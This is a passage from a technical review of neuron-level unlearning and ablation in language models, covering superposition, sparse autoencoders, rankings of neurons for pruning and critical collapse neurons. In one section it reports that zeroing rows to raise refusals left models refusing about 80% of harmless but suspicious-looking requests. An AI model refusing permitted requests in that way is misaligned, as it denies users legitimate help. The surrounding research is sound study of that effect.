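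The choice of neurons did affect what survived. When neurons chosen by a simple activity score were retrained in the same way, the model lost almost everything, including 94% of its accuracy on the retain set. Misdirecting the whole model was nearly as destructive. So the path was a better place to edit than these alternatives. Showing that the path score made the difference would require retraining the same number of random neurons in each layer. Random neurons might be just as safe to edit, because most of them matter little to anything else.

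The last two rows of the table are puzzling. Text-only questions never pass through the vision layers, so editing the image path alone left accuracy on those questions in the forget set at exactly 49.6%, as expected. Editing the text path alone lowered it to 41.6%, but editing both paths lowered it to 9.3%. The extra loss of 32 points must come from differences in how the language neurons were trained, or from chance variation between runs. With 10% and 15% of people to forget, the full method lowered accuracy only to 36.4% and 33.1%, so the result for 5% may have been an unusually strong run.

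## Two kinds of distributed storage

Spread and overlap could each explain one of the failures described so far. Zeroing the path in Qwen removed little of what the model knew about the 25 people, perhaps because that knowledge is spread over many other neurons. Zeroing a larger share of neurons with MANU harmed knowledge of everyone else almost as much as knowledge of the people to be forgotten, perhaps because the model uses the same neurons for both.

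### Each kind without the other

Suppose 100 neurons each supply 1% of a model's support for one fact and do nothing else. The fact is then spread without overlap. Zeroing ten of the neurons leaves 90% of the support, which may be enough for the model to give the same answer. Zeroing all 100 removes the fact and harms nothing else.

Suppose a single neuron has an activation of 1 when the text concerns fact A and −1 when it concerns fact B, and later layers respond to the sign. The two facts overlap in this neuron, but neither is spread across several neurons. Zeroing the neuron removes both facts, and no better ranking of neurons could avoid that.

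Whether neurons overlap also depends on what counts as one piece of knowledge. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses several ways to represent coloured shapes, taken from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 possible objects:

| Code | Neurons needed | Neurons active for one object | Objects that activate one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
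| One neuron per object | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| One neuron per colour and one per shape | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| A binary number for each object | 4 | 0 to 4 | 8 |

In the second code, the "green" neuron serves the green square and three other objects, so zeroing it cannot delete the green square alone. It can, however, cleanly delete the colour green. Olah calls this kind of sharing composition. In the binary code, the eight objects that share a neuron need not have anything in common, and Olah calls this superposition.

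Facts could share neurons in either way. A neuron that represents Dublin might help a model name both Ireland's capital and a writer's birthplace. Zeroing it would damage the model's recall of both facts, even though the neuron has a single, clear meaning.

### One algorithm in two networks

Comparing two networks that use different numbers of neurons to compute the same thing can help show how spread affects a deletion test. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. The networks, which were not transformers, had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the researchers studied the first layer. Networks trained on this task often memorise their examples first and only much later learn to solve new ones, a delay called grokking.

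The researchers measured how evenly a layer uses its neurons from the lengths a_j of their outgoing weight vectors:

$$\text{effective number of neurons}=\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Four neurons with lengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 4/2 = 2 effective neurons, while four neurons of equal length give 4. With ordinary training, the layer had about 154 effective neurons, and about 84 of the 256 were nearly unused. Weight decay caused this. It shrinks every weight a little at each training step, and a neuron whose gradient is too small to counteract the shrinkage gradually becomes unused.

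In the second kind of network, the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a gradient of the same size. This raised the effective number to 254. Both networks used the same algorithm, which represents the numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles. Average accuracy on new sums was 99.8% in the concentrated network and 97.6% in the distributed one.

They then zeroed neurons in five different orders:

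| Neurons zeroed first | Measure | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Average accuracy as the share removed rises from 0 to 80% | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Largest outgoing weights | Same | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Most damaging to remove | Neurons removed before accuracy falls below 0.5 | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing weights | Share removed with accuracy still above 0.9 | 62% | 20% |
| Least damaging to remove | Neurons removed with accuracy still above 0.9 | 191 | 160 |

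The distributed network did better in the first three rows, as expected if no small group of neurons is indispensable. The concentrated network did better in the last two. Those rows are in effect retention tests, because the most important neurons stay until the end, and the concentrated network can lose its unused neurons without performing worse.

The order of removal also changes how distributed a single network appears. The distributed network needed about 205 of its 256 neurons to stay above 0.9 when the researchers removed neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, but only 96 when they removed the least damaging neuron at each step. A retention curve can therefore climb slowly because the ranking is poor as well as because the knowledge is spread across many neurons. This may partly explain why two rankings gave such different curves for Qwen.

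The difference was larger with 2,048 neurons per layer, where both networks started at 99.8%, so it probably did not arise just because the distributed network had started closer to the 0.9 threshold. When neurons were ranked by outgoing weight, the concentrated network needed 143 to stay above 95% and the distributed one needed 1,692. When the least damaging neuron was removed each time, they needed only 73 and 171, so the ratio fell from about 12 to 2.3.

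This procedure recalculates each neuron's effect after every removal, so it accounts for neurons that can replace one another. That probably helps, but the comparison does not isolate the contribution of scoring neurons jointly, because the other ranking uses only the size of the weights and never measures a neuron's effect.

A network can have outgoing weights of nearly equal length and still need only a minority of its neurons. One network trained with AdamW, a different version of the training algorithm, had an effective count of 93% of its 256 neurons. It needed only 77 of them to stay above 95%, about as many as the concentrated network, which needed 70. Sager and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different things.

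How concentrated a skill is may therefore depend more on the training method than on the skill. Of eight other training algorithms, only one produced a distributed network. Dropout also spread the computation, raising the effective share of neurons from about 60% to 95%. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. Both can be true, since many specialised neurons can serve the same skill. When a trained network was switched to equal gradients, its outgoing weights became almost even within 300 passes through the data, and accuracy stayed above 98%.

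These networks learned only one skill, so the experiment could not measure how much zeroing harms other knowledge. The task also had only 961 possible questions. The training method similarly affected how many neurons went unused in a language model of 30 million parameters. With the ordinary method, 24% were nearly unused, but this fell to 1.3% when the researchers balanced the weight decay across neurons and 0.9% when they used AdamW. They did not test how zeroing affected that model's knowledge.

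### Why neurons overlap

The properties of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this is about Dublin", are usually called features. If a model has to represent more features than it has neurons, it cannot give each feature its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this as a consequence of the pigeonhole principle.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* how this sharing can work. They trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. When features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, with two sharing each number. One feature of each pair made the number positive and the other made it negative, as with facts A and B.

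The arithmetic for one pair is simple. If the features have strengths x₁ and x₂, the network stores

$$h=x_1-x_2$$

and recovers them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, it recovers 1 and 0, which is correct. With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it recovers 0 and 1, which is also correct. If both features are present, h is 0 and the network loses both. This interference costs little if the features rarely occur together, which is why superposition suits sparse features.

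When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if they have equal length, a feature of strength 1 also makes each of its neighbours appear present at a strength of cos 72°, or about 0.31. Most of the features now use both numbers, and each number serves several features, so spread and overlap occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have far more room.

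The two numbers in these toy networks have no activation function of their own, unlike feed-forward neurons. Elhage and colleagues argue that an activation function makes features more likely to line up with single neurons, while superposition makes this less likely. They found networks with some neurons that respond to one feature and some polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, but they say it is very unclear how far the results extend to real models. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), superposition may explain only some polysemantic neurons.

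### The cost of overlap in unlearning

Superposition suggests that unlearning does more harm when the forget and retain sets share more of the network. This is hard to test because researchers usually compare different topics or unlearning methods, which also differ in other ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and unlearning methods the same and varied only the model.

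They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each block, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. For the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model, they updated only the reserved weights on biology articles, and they trained the model to predict a tenth of the other articles with those weights set to zero. The longer a model trained this way, the further its final-layer vectors for biology articles were from those for other articles.

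The researchers then tried to make each model forget biology, and compared how much this harmed the models' other knowledge once loss on biology had risen by the same amount in each. A form of gradient ascent did about a quarter as much harm in the most disentangled models as in the ordinary one. The ratio was about the same with representation misdirection, the technique that MIP-Editor uses for retraining, although the harm was very small in all six models. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the harm in the ordinary model was only 1.3 times that in the most disentangled models, and the margins of error overlapped.

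This is the best evidence so far that shared structure causes collateral damage, but it doesn't isolate the effect of overlap between neurons. The special training should also concentrate biology knowledge in the reserved neurons, so the models probably also differ in how widely that knowledge is spread. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They also measured entanglement from whole vectors in the last layer, without checking which neurons serve both topics, and their unlearning methods retrain weights instead of zeroing neurons.

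### Neurons shared between subjects

A retention test can check for overlap more directly by keeping only the neurons chosen for one subject and measuring how well the model does on another. Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) did this in *DART-ing Through the Drift* while developing DART, a method that speeds up language models by leaving out neurons that aren't currently needed. DART scores each neuron by summing its squared activations over a stretch of text, then keeps the highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

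The researchers used short prompts from one subject of the MMLU exam to choose which half of the feed-forward neurons to keep, zeroed the rest, and tested the model on 20 subjects. They repeated this with Llama models of three and eight billion parameters. A model usually scored highest on a subject with the neurons chosen for that subject. In the larger model, though, neurons chosen for high school mathematics also worked well for college mathematics, statistics, accounting and econometrics.

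In the smaller model, neurons chosen for one subject often worked almost as well for another subject as its own neurons. The differences were sharper in the larger model, where world religions, for example, did clearly better with its own neurons than with those of most other subjects. Tyagi and colleagues conclude that small models have to reuse neurons for several subjects, while larger models can use separate ones.

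That is plausible and fits the theory of superposition, but the test is weak. Half of a model's neurons is such a large set that even two halves chosen at random would share about half their members. Any useful selection must also include neurons for reading English and answering multiple-choice questions, which every subject needs. The smaller model was less accurate from the start (58% on MMLU, against 67%), which leaves less room for differences between subjects. Two models are also too few to establish a trend with size.

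The same work also gives one example of separation rather than overlap. The researchers asked a model to write about electric cars and then about Italian food. After 100 tokens on cars, they zeroed the half of the neurons that had mattered least so far. The model kept writing fluently about cars, but when it reached the food it produced only headings, such as "Regional Differences in Cooking Styles (continued)". When they restored the neurons at token 400, it wrote normally about pasta and risotto. Some neurons needed for food were evidently not needed for cars, and zeroing them made what the model knew about food inaccessible without erasing it.

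Tyagi and colleagues also looked for differences in how widely knowledge of each subject is spread across neurons. They removed 70% of the neurons from one layer at a time in the smaller model. Accuracy on high school biology often improved, while accuracy on world history consistently fell. They infer that biology relies on a small set of neurons and history on many. But MMLU's world history questions include long passages, so the model may have lost reading ability rather than knowledge of history.

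Li and Subramani selected neurons much more strictly and found little overlap except between closely related tasks. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they found the 10% of neurons with the highest gradient-based scores, then kept only those in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. Zeroing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than zeroing another task's neurons did.

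However, these recurring neurons typically made up only about 4% of the set for any one example, so most of the neurons that mattered for one addition problem were not among those that mattered for addition in general. A test on a single example would miss this spread, which resembles the finding that different wordings of a fact lead to different neurons. Removing a whole skill may therefore require zeroing many neurons that each matter only occasionally. Part of the variety may come from the scoring, since a second attribution method gave mostly different neurons for the same tasks.

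Larger units gave the opposite result. When Li and Subramani used attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as units, about 89% of an example's set recurred across the task. But removing one task's set harmed other tasks almost as much as removing their own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. So overlap depends on the size of the unit a researcher chooses.

### Features instead of neurons

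If a piece of knowledge is a pattern across several neurons, removing the pattern might work better than zeroing individual neurons. Suppose fact A adds (1, 1) to the activations of two neurons, and fact B adds (1, −1). When both are present, the activations are (2, 0). Zeroing the first neuron gives (0, 0), which destroys both facts, while zeroing the second changes nothing. Subtracting A's pattern leaves (1, −1), which is B's pattern.

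Sparse autoencoders are a way to find such patterns. An autoencoder converts a vector of activations h into a longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$f=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}f+b_{dec}$$

Each column of W_dec is the pattern that one feature adds to the activations, and σ sets weak features to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_0$$

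where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second counts the features in use. The result is a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared erasing features with erasing neurons. Their group had previously found different neurons for different wordings of a fact. They used two Gemma-2 models, for which Google had released autoencoders, and the same kind of factual prompts as Dai and colleagues. Removing the most active feature lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as zeroing one neuron. Removing all the selected features lowered it by about 85%, compared with about 45% for all the selected neurons.

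These features came from the token's vector after the feed-forward layer. That vector also carries information from every earlier layer, so removing part of it naturally has a larger effect than removing one neuron from one layer. Features of the feed-forward activations are a fairer comparison. Removing all the selected ones had nearly as large an effect, which was still much larger than the effect of removing neurons.

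A more serious problem is that the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's rebuilt version, minus the chosen features, and compared the result with the untouched model. The rebuilding is never perfect, so it could account for some of the loss. They describe no control in which they rebuilt the activations without removing any features.

They also tested features for unlearning. They trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then tried to remove them. In the neuron version, they zeroed the value vectors of the selected neurons. In the feature version, called FeatureEdit, they used each feature's pattern to decide which feed-forward weights to zero. The approximate results were:

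| | Neurons | FeatureEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions the model failed | 65% | 80% |
| Reworded private questions the model failed | 25% | 70% |
| Unrelated questions the model still answered | 20% | 70% |
| Change in perplexity | 30% | 10% |

FeatureEdit was better on every measure, especially on reworded questions. But the neuron version is a weak baseline, because it made the model fail about 80% of unrelated questions and only 65% of the private questions it was meant to fail. In the same group's earlier experiments on Llama, zeroing neurons preserved up to 90% of unrelated answers, although it also removed less of the targeted knowledge.

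It is also unclear which weights FeatureEdit zeroes. The text describes individual weights, but the formula uses a feature's index to pick a row of the weight matrix, and there are many more features than rows. The formula could also be read as zeroing whole value vectors, as the neuron method does. The advantage would then come from using features to choose neurons rather than from editing smaller units. Chen and colleagues call their way of translating features into weights suboptimal.

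### Do features belong to the model?

A model's neurons are fixed once training ends, but its features depend on the autoencoder used to find them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, and they shared only 30% of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that features also depend on the autoencoder's size. Small autoencoders miss some features, and the features of large ones can often be broken down into combinations of features from smaller ones.

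*The Knowledge Microscope* offers a partial answer. In autoencoders up to eight times larger than the smallest, about 88% or more of the active features appeared at the list positions the paper had predicted from the smallest one. This result is hard to interpret because the order of features in a separately trained autoencoder is normally arbitrary.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger answer. It estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in another autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details. But together they reflected structure that did reappear, though each autoencoder divided it into features differently. This weakens the objection for common features.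 It may not help much with unlearning one person's data, since a detail that appears only a few times in training could easily be among the unstable features.

Neurons may also be better units than these comparisons suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". Earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output in place of its neurons. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the neurons' activations than when they used those coordinates.

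They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a score that treats the network as linear around a particular input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. Neurons had been somewhat less efficient than features under integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP, so it was partly due to the score. About 200 neurons chosen with RelP passed both a retention test and a deletion test almost perfectly. In these tests, they replaced the ablated activations with means and counted the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units.

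Such a small set is strong evidence against wide spread, at least for this rule of grammar. It is little evidence about overlap, because Arora and colleagues measured only whether the model chose the right verb form. The same 200 neurons could also be necessary for many other things, in which case zeroing them would break subject-verb agreement efficiently but damage those other abilities too.

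## Seven ways of ranking neurons compared

Most comparisons so far set a new method against one or two others, often with a test that suits the new one. *Faithfulness to Refusal*, from July 2026, compares seven rankings on the same models with the same test of general language ability. It also tests five of the seven on a single behaviour, refusing harmful requests.

Each neuron ranked here is a row of a weight matrix. A matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx, and each row produces one number in that output. Setting the row and its bias to zero fixes that number at zero. Each block of these models has seven weight matrices, four in attention and three in the feed-forward layer. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 rows across all its blocks.

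The feed-forward layers are gated, so two of their matrices hold the neurons' incoming weights, and zeroing a neuron's row in either one zeroes the neuron. Each row of the third matrix holds one coordinate from every neuron's value vector. Zeroing one of these rows leaves the neurons active but stops the layer from changing one number in the token's vector.

The test is harsher than it sounds, because zeroing 30% of the rows at random silences about half of the feed-forward neurons. A neuron stays active only if it keeps both of its incoming rows, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time.

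### The seven rankings

The researchers calculated the scores from 128 short passages of Wikipedia text, except for the first two, which need no text.

- **Random** gives every row a random score.
- **Magnitude** is the average size of the weights in the row.
- **Wanda** multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives, then adds up the results along the row.
- **Mean activation** is the average size of the row's output.
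- **Relevance propagation** divides the model's output score among the units that produced it, layer by layer, from the end of the network to the beginning.
- **Integrated gradients** is the score that Dai and colleagues used, here with 16 steps.
- **The combined ranking** averages a row's positions in the relevance propagation and integrated gradients lists.

Wanda's score for row i is

$$s_i=\sum_j |W_{ij}|\cdot \mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$$

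where RMS(X_j) is the typical size of input j. Suppose a row has weights of 0.5 and −2, and the inputs typically have sizes of 4 and 0.1. The weights contribute 2 and 0.2, so the smaller weight matters more. This version is an adaptation. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), Wanda removes individual weights and compares each one only with others that feed the same output. It never has to decide whether one row matters more than another, which is all the adapted version does.

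*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that in relevance propagation, the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total. If two neurons contribute 7 and 3 to an output score of 10, they receive relevance of 7 and 3. If the first neuron's activation came equally from two units in the layer below, each unit receives 3.5. The calculation takes one backward pass, compared with 16 for integrated gradients.

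All seven methods score each row on its own, including the combined ranking, which merges two ratings of the same row. The researchers did not test a score for whole sets of rows, such as the joint score for neuron paths, so their results cannot show whether one would have done better.

### Zeroing the bottom and the top of each list

The main measure is perplexity. For a text of T tokens, it is

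$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where P is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the typical (geometric mean) probability is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. LLaMA 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one that guessed evenly among them would have a perplexity of about 128,000.

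The researchers put all of a model's rows in one list, zeroed the 30% with the lowest scores and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text. A good ranking should keep the damage small. Separately, they zeroed the 30% with the highest scores, which should do great damage. The first is a retention test that keeps 70% of the rows, and the second is a deletion test. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with the average accuracy on eight standard tasks in the last column:

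| Ranking | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed | Accuracy, lowest 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing zeroed | 10.6 | 10.6 | 67.1% |
| Combined | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 39.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 38.3% |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8.32 million | 29.2% |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 29.9% |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 28.5% |
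| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.6% |
| Magnitude | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 30.8% |

Even with the best ranking, zeroing damaged the model. The typical probability of the right token fell from about 1 in 11 to 1 in 66, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 76.6% to 9.2%. Zeroing only the lowest 5% of the combined ranking raised perplexity to 12.6. Either very few rows are idle or none of these methods is good at finding them.

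The largest perplexities in the table are not worth comparing. A perplexity above 128,000 is worse than giving every token equal probability, which means the model has become confident in the wrong tokens. Wanda's 360,083 is no real improvement on the random list's 762,286, since both models are useless. Relevance propagation gave a much lower perplexity than either, but its accuracy on the eight tasks was still no higher than the random list's.

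The researchers summarise each ranking by subtracting the first perplexity from the second, arguing that this cancels the general damage from removing so many rows. But damage that makes every token ten times less likely multiplies both perplexities by ten, so 20 and 100 become 200 and 1,000, and the difference grows from 80 to 800. Dividing the second by the first would give 5 both times. The difference also depends almost entirely on the deletion test. Relevance propagation therefore comes first, although zeroing its lowest-ranked rows left perplexity more than eight times as high as zeroing those ranked lowest by integrated gradients.

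The pattern held in four other models. Zeroing the lowest 30% by relevance propagation, integrated gradients or their combination left perplexities between 120 and 993, while every other ranking left them at 48,000 or more. Gemma-3-12B was an exception at lower rates. Zeroing the lowest 10% by Wanda or mean activation left its perplexity at exactly 19.0, while the other three data-based rankings raised it to between 36 and 57. Gemma 3 has a part for processing images, which is idle when the input is text. If the researchers included its rows, Wanda and mean activation would rank them lowest, and zeroing them would not change the perplexity.

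Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a particular skill has survived. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, gave GPT-2 unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The intact model chose the right name 94.8% of the time. Zeroing the 30% of feed-forward neurons with the smallest incoming weights raised perplexity from 11.5 to 74.6, while zeroing 30% of attention heads at random raised it to 140.1. Yet the model with zeroed neurons chose the right name only 17.7% of the time and had come to prefer the wrong one, while the model with zeroed heads was right 36.4% of the time. Faumi and Sumanathilaka blame the loss of the neurons with the largest weights, though they describe the method as removing those with the smallest.

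### Why the most reproducible rankings did worst

An easy way to judge a ranking is to recalculate it from more text and see whether it changes. The researchers compared rankings based on 8 passages with rankings based on all 128, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. It was 0.9998 for Wanda, 0.994 for mean activation, 0.965 for integrated gradients, 0.945 for the combined ranking and 0.913 for relevance propagation. Wanda and mean activation, the two most reproducible rankings, were also the two that destroyed the model when used to choose which neurons to zero.

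A score that hardly depends on the text can easily give reproducible rankings. Ranking rows by their position in the matrix, for example, would give the same list every time and be useless. Magnitude also uses no text, and it did worst of the seven. Wanda's score consists largely of weights too, and mean activation mostly reflects a row's normal scale. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation depend on which tokens the model has to predict, so their rankings change as more passages come in.

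This explains how a stable ranking can be bad, but not why these rankings did so much damage. Part of the reason may be that each method ranked rows from different layers in a single list. Magnitude and Wanda scored rows in late layers highest, while relevance propagation and integrated gradients scored those in early and middle layers highest. Zeroing the lowest-ranked rows in Wanda's list would therefore remove many from early layers, where errors affect every later layer. Wanda and integrated gradients ranked the rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B in nearly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.58. The explanation fits mean activation less well, because its scores were fairly even across that model's layers.

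Integrated gradients were more reproducible than relevance propagation and also did better, so stability isn't a fault in itself. Selective pruning divides a neuron's activity on one dataset by its activity on another, which cancels much of the difference in scale between rows, so the failure of mean activation doesn't count directly against it.

### The right rows or only the right layers

A ranking can do well because it selects the right rows or because it happens to select the right layers. A layer-matched random control separates these explanations. The researchers counted how many rows a ranking had selected from each layer, then drew the same number from that layer at random.

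For integrated gradients, the control gave a perplexity of 1,301 with 30% of the rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B zeroed, compared with 97.8 for the ranking itself, so the choice of rows within each layer clearly mattered. For relevance propagation, the control did better than the ranking, with 459 against 830 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 649 against 724 in Qwen3-8B. At this end of the list, all of relevance propagation's advantage over a random list seems to have come from its choice of layers. The researchers compare both controls with the combined ranking's 66.1, which doesn't show this.

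A few badly misplaced rows could explain why relevance propagation did poorly. Zeroing the 5% of rows it ranked lowest raised perplexity to 71.3, compared with 13.3 for integrated gradients. When the researchers averaged its ranks with a shuffled copy of the integrated gradients ranks, which carries no information, perplexity with 30% of rows zeroed fell from 830 to 119. Noise should make a good ranking worse, so relevance propagation probably placed some important rows at the very bottom.

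They also tried zeroing only the rows that both methods had placed in their lowest 30%, which left perplexity almost unchanged at 10.7. Zeroing only the rows that relevance propagation alone had placed there gave 28.0. They conclude that disagreement between the methods is informative, because 28.0 is better than the combined ranking's 66.1. But these sets should be smaller than the one that gave 66.1. Judging by how much the two lists overlap, about 20% of the model's rows would be in both and 10% only in relevance propagation's. Zeroing 10% of rows by the combined ranking gave 16.2, so 28.0 is no improvement if the researchers did not add rows to make the sets equal. The 10.7 is also odd, because the combined ranking's lowest 5% should lie almost entirely within the shared set, yet zeroing those rows alone gave 12.6.

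### Making a model refuse

In the second test, the researchers tried to make chat models refuse harmful requests more often by zeroing rows. They scored each row by how much it pushed the model towards complying with harmful requests, beyond its effect on similar harmless ones, and subtracted a penalty based on how important the row was to ordinary text. They then zeroed the highest-scoring rows, usually between 0.5% and 10% of the total.

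The unedited LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 48.8% of the test requests involving hate. Editing raised the refusal rate to 82.4% with relevance propagation, 84.4% with integrated gradients and 84.6% with the combined ranking. The edited models still answered nearly all of the matching harmless requests. However, they refused about 80% of harmless requests that look suspicious, up from 30%, and their accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 22 to 27 percentage points from 51%.

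Relevance propagation and integrated gradients reached similar results with largely different rows. Of the rows that either method ranked in its top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both lists, for every model and every category of harm. The overlap with a random list was about 0.5%.

With 2% of the rows zeroed, the model refused 81.4% of the hate requests in this comparison when relevance propagation chose the rows, and an average of 27.4% when they were chosen at random from the same layers. The choice of rows within each layer therefore mattered, although the random control was not quite fair. The penalty had steered relevance propagation away from rows that ordinary text depends on, while the control could include them and damage the model in other ways. A better control would draw only from rows in the same layers that matter equally little to ordinary text. The gap was larger for medical requests,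 at 76.8% against 0.3%, but this edit zeroed 10% of the rows and left the model unable to solve any of the mathematics problems.

The researchers call each set of rows sufficient because zeroing it is enough to produce refusals. They do not claim that any row is necessary, and they infer that refusal is redundant, meaning that many sets of rows can produce it. In a retention test, "sufficient" instead means that the chosen neurons can preserve something on their own.

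The toy network a × b shows why such a result can't identify a unique location. Zeroing either neuron stops the output, so two researchers could both succeed with lists that have no neurons in common. Complying with a request may likewise depend on a long series of steps, with the model refusing if any of them fails. The zeroed rows were chosen because they promote compliance, so they are unlikely to be where the ability to refuse is stored. When zeroing one set of neurons deletes a fact, zeroing an entirely different set might have deleted it too.

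### Neurons that every answer depends on

Penalizing neurons for their importance to ordinary text made sense because zeroing a handful of neurons can leave a model unable to write at all, as the failures of selective pruning suggested.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for such neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models on which Liu and colleagues tested MANU. They ranked neurons by activation while the model described photographs of ten kinds of object, then zeroed them from the top of the list. Zeroing five of the roughly 352,000 feed-forward neurons in the model's language part was enough to break it. Three of the five were near the beginning of the network and two near the end. For photographs of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to about 8,800, and the model stopped producing meaningful text.

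The same five neurons had this effect for all ten kinds of object, and the collapse also occurred on prompts without an image. Zeroing five random neurons did almost nothing. When Lu, Tang and Cavallaro instead zeroed outputs of the layer's third matrix, which correspond to the matrix's rows in the audit, they needed to zero only four.

A second model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after they zeroed between 1,200 and 10,600 feed-forward neurons, depending on the object. They suggest that InstructBLIP is more robust. But they ranked its neurons by activation multiplied by gradient and LLaVA's by activation alone, so the ranking may have missed a smaller set. They acknowledge that the sets they found may not be the smallest possible.

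Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found critical sets of 3 to 45 units in all 21 text models they tested. Most of the units were again outputs of the third feed-forward matrix. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, zeroing five units raised perplexity from 10.9 to 1.48 million. Three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which ranged from factual questions to programming, after their critical units were zeroed. The researchers found the same critical units in each model whatever text or language they used, provided the text was longer than ten tokens.

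The units in these sets can substitute for one another, like a and b in max(a, b). In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing all four critical units raised perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million, but zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9, and zeroing any one to at most 18.5. A test that removed one unit at a time would miss the collapse. This is strong evidence for testing units in groups, but finding the critical units did not require a joint score. Qin and colleagues ranked each unit separately by how much its activation changed when they added noise to the input, then zeroed the top-ranked units together.

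The random list more likely did so badly in the audit because it silenced half of the feed-forward neurons than because it removed critical units. If LLaMA-3.1-8B also has five critical units that can compensate for one another, a random 30% of the rows would include all five only about once in 400 tries.

Unlearning researchers could mistake these units for the place where a particular fact is stored. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for the capital of France and zeroed its three critical units one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. Judged on that question alone, the three units would seem to store the capital of France. Only a test on a retain set would show that the model can no longer answer anything else either.

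## Knowledge placed in known weights, and knowledge that returns

Two rankings of neurons can agree and both be wrong. A researcher might treat the neurons that integrated gradients rank highest as the true location of a fact, then find that a new method picks most of the same ones. The agreement may only mean that both methods tend to pick the same kind of neuron, such as those that promote common function words. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call such a check circular because it tests neither method against independent evidence.

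A deletion test doesn't establish where a model stores knowledge, since zeroing two largely different sets of rows made the same model refuse harmful requests. To establish this, researchers need to choose the location before the model learns the material. Chang and colleagues did so when they trained sentences into chosen neurons, but they used those neurons to evaluate rankings of neurons, not unlearning methods.

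### Personal data in a random 5% of the weights

Boglioni and colleagues used two open OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups. Each person had details such as an email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence number. They assigned each group a random 5% of the model's weights, with no overlap between groups, and excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks.

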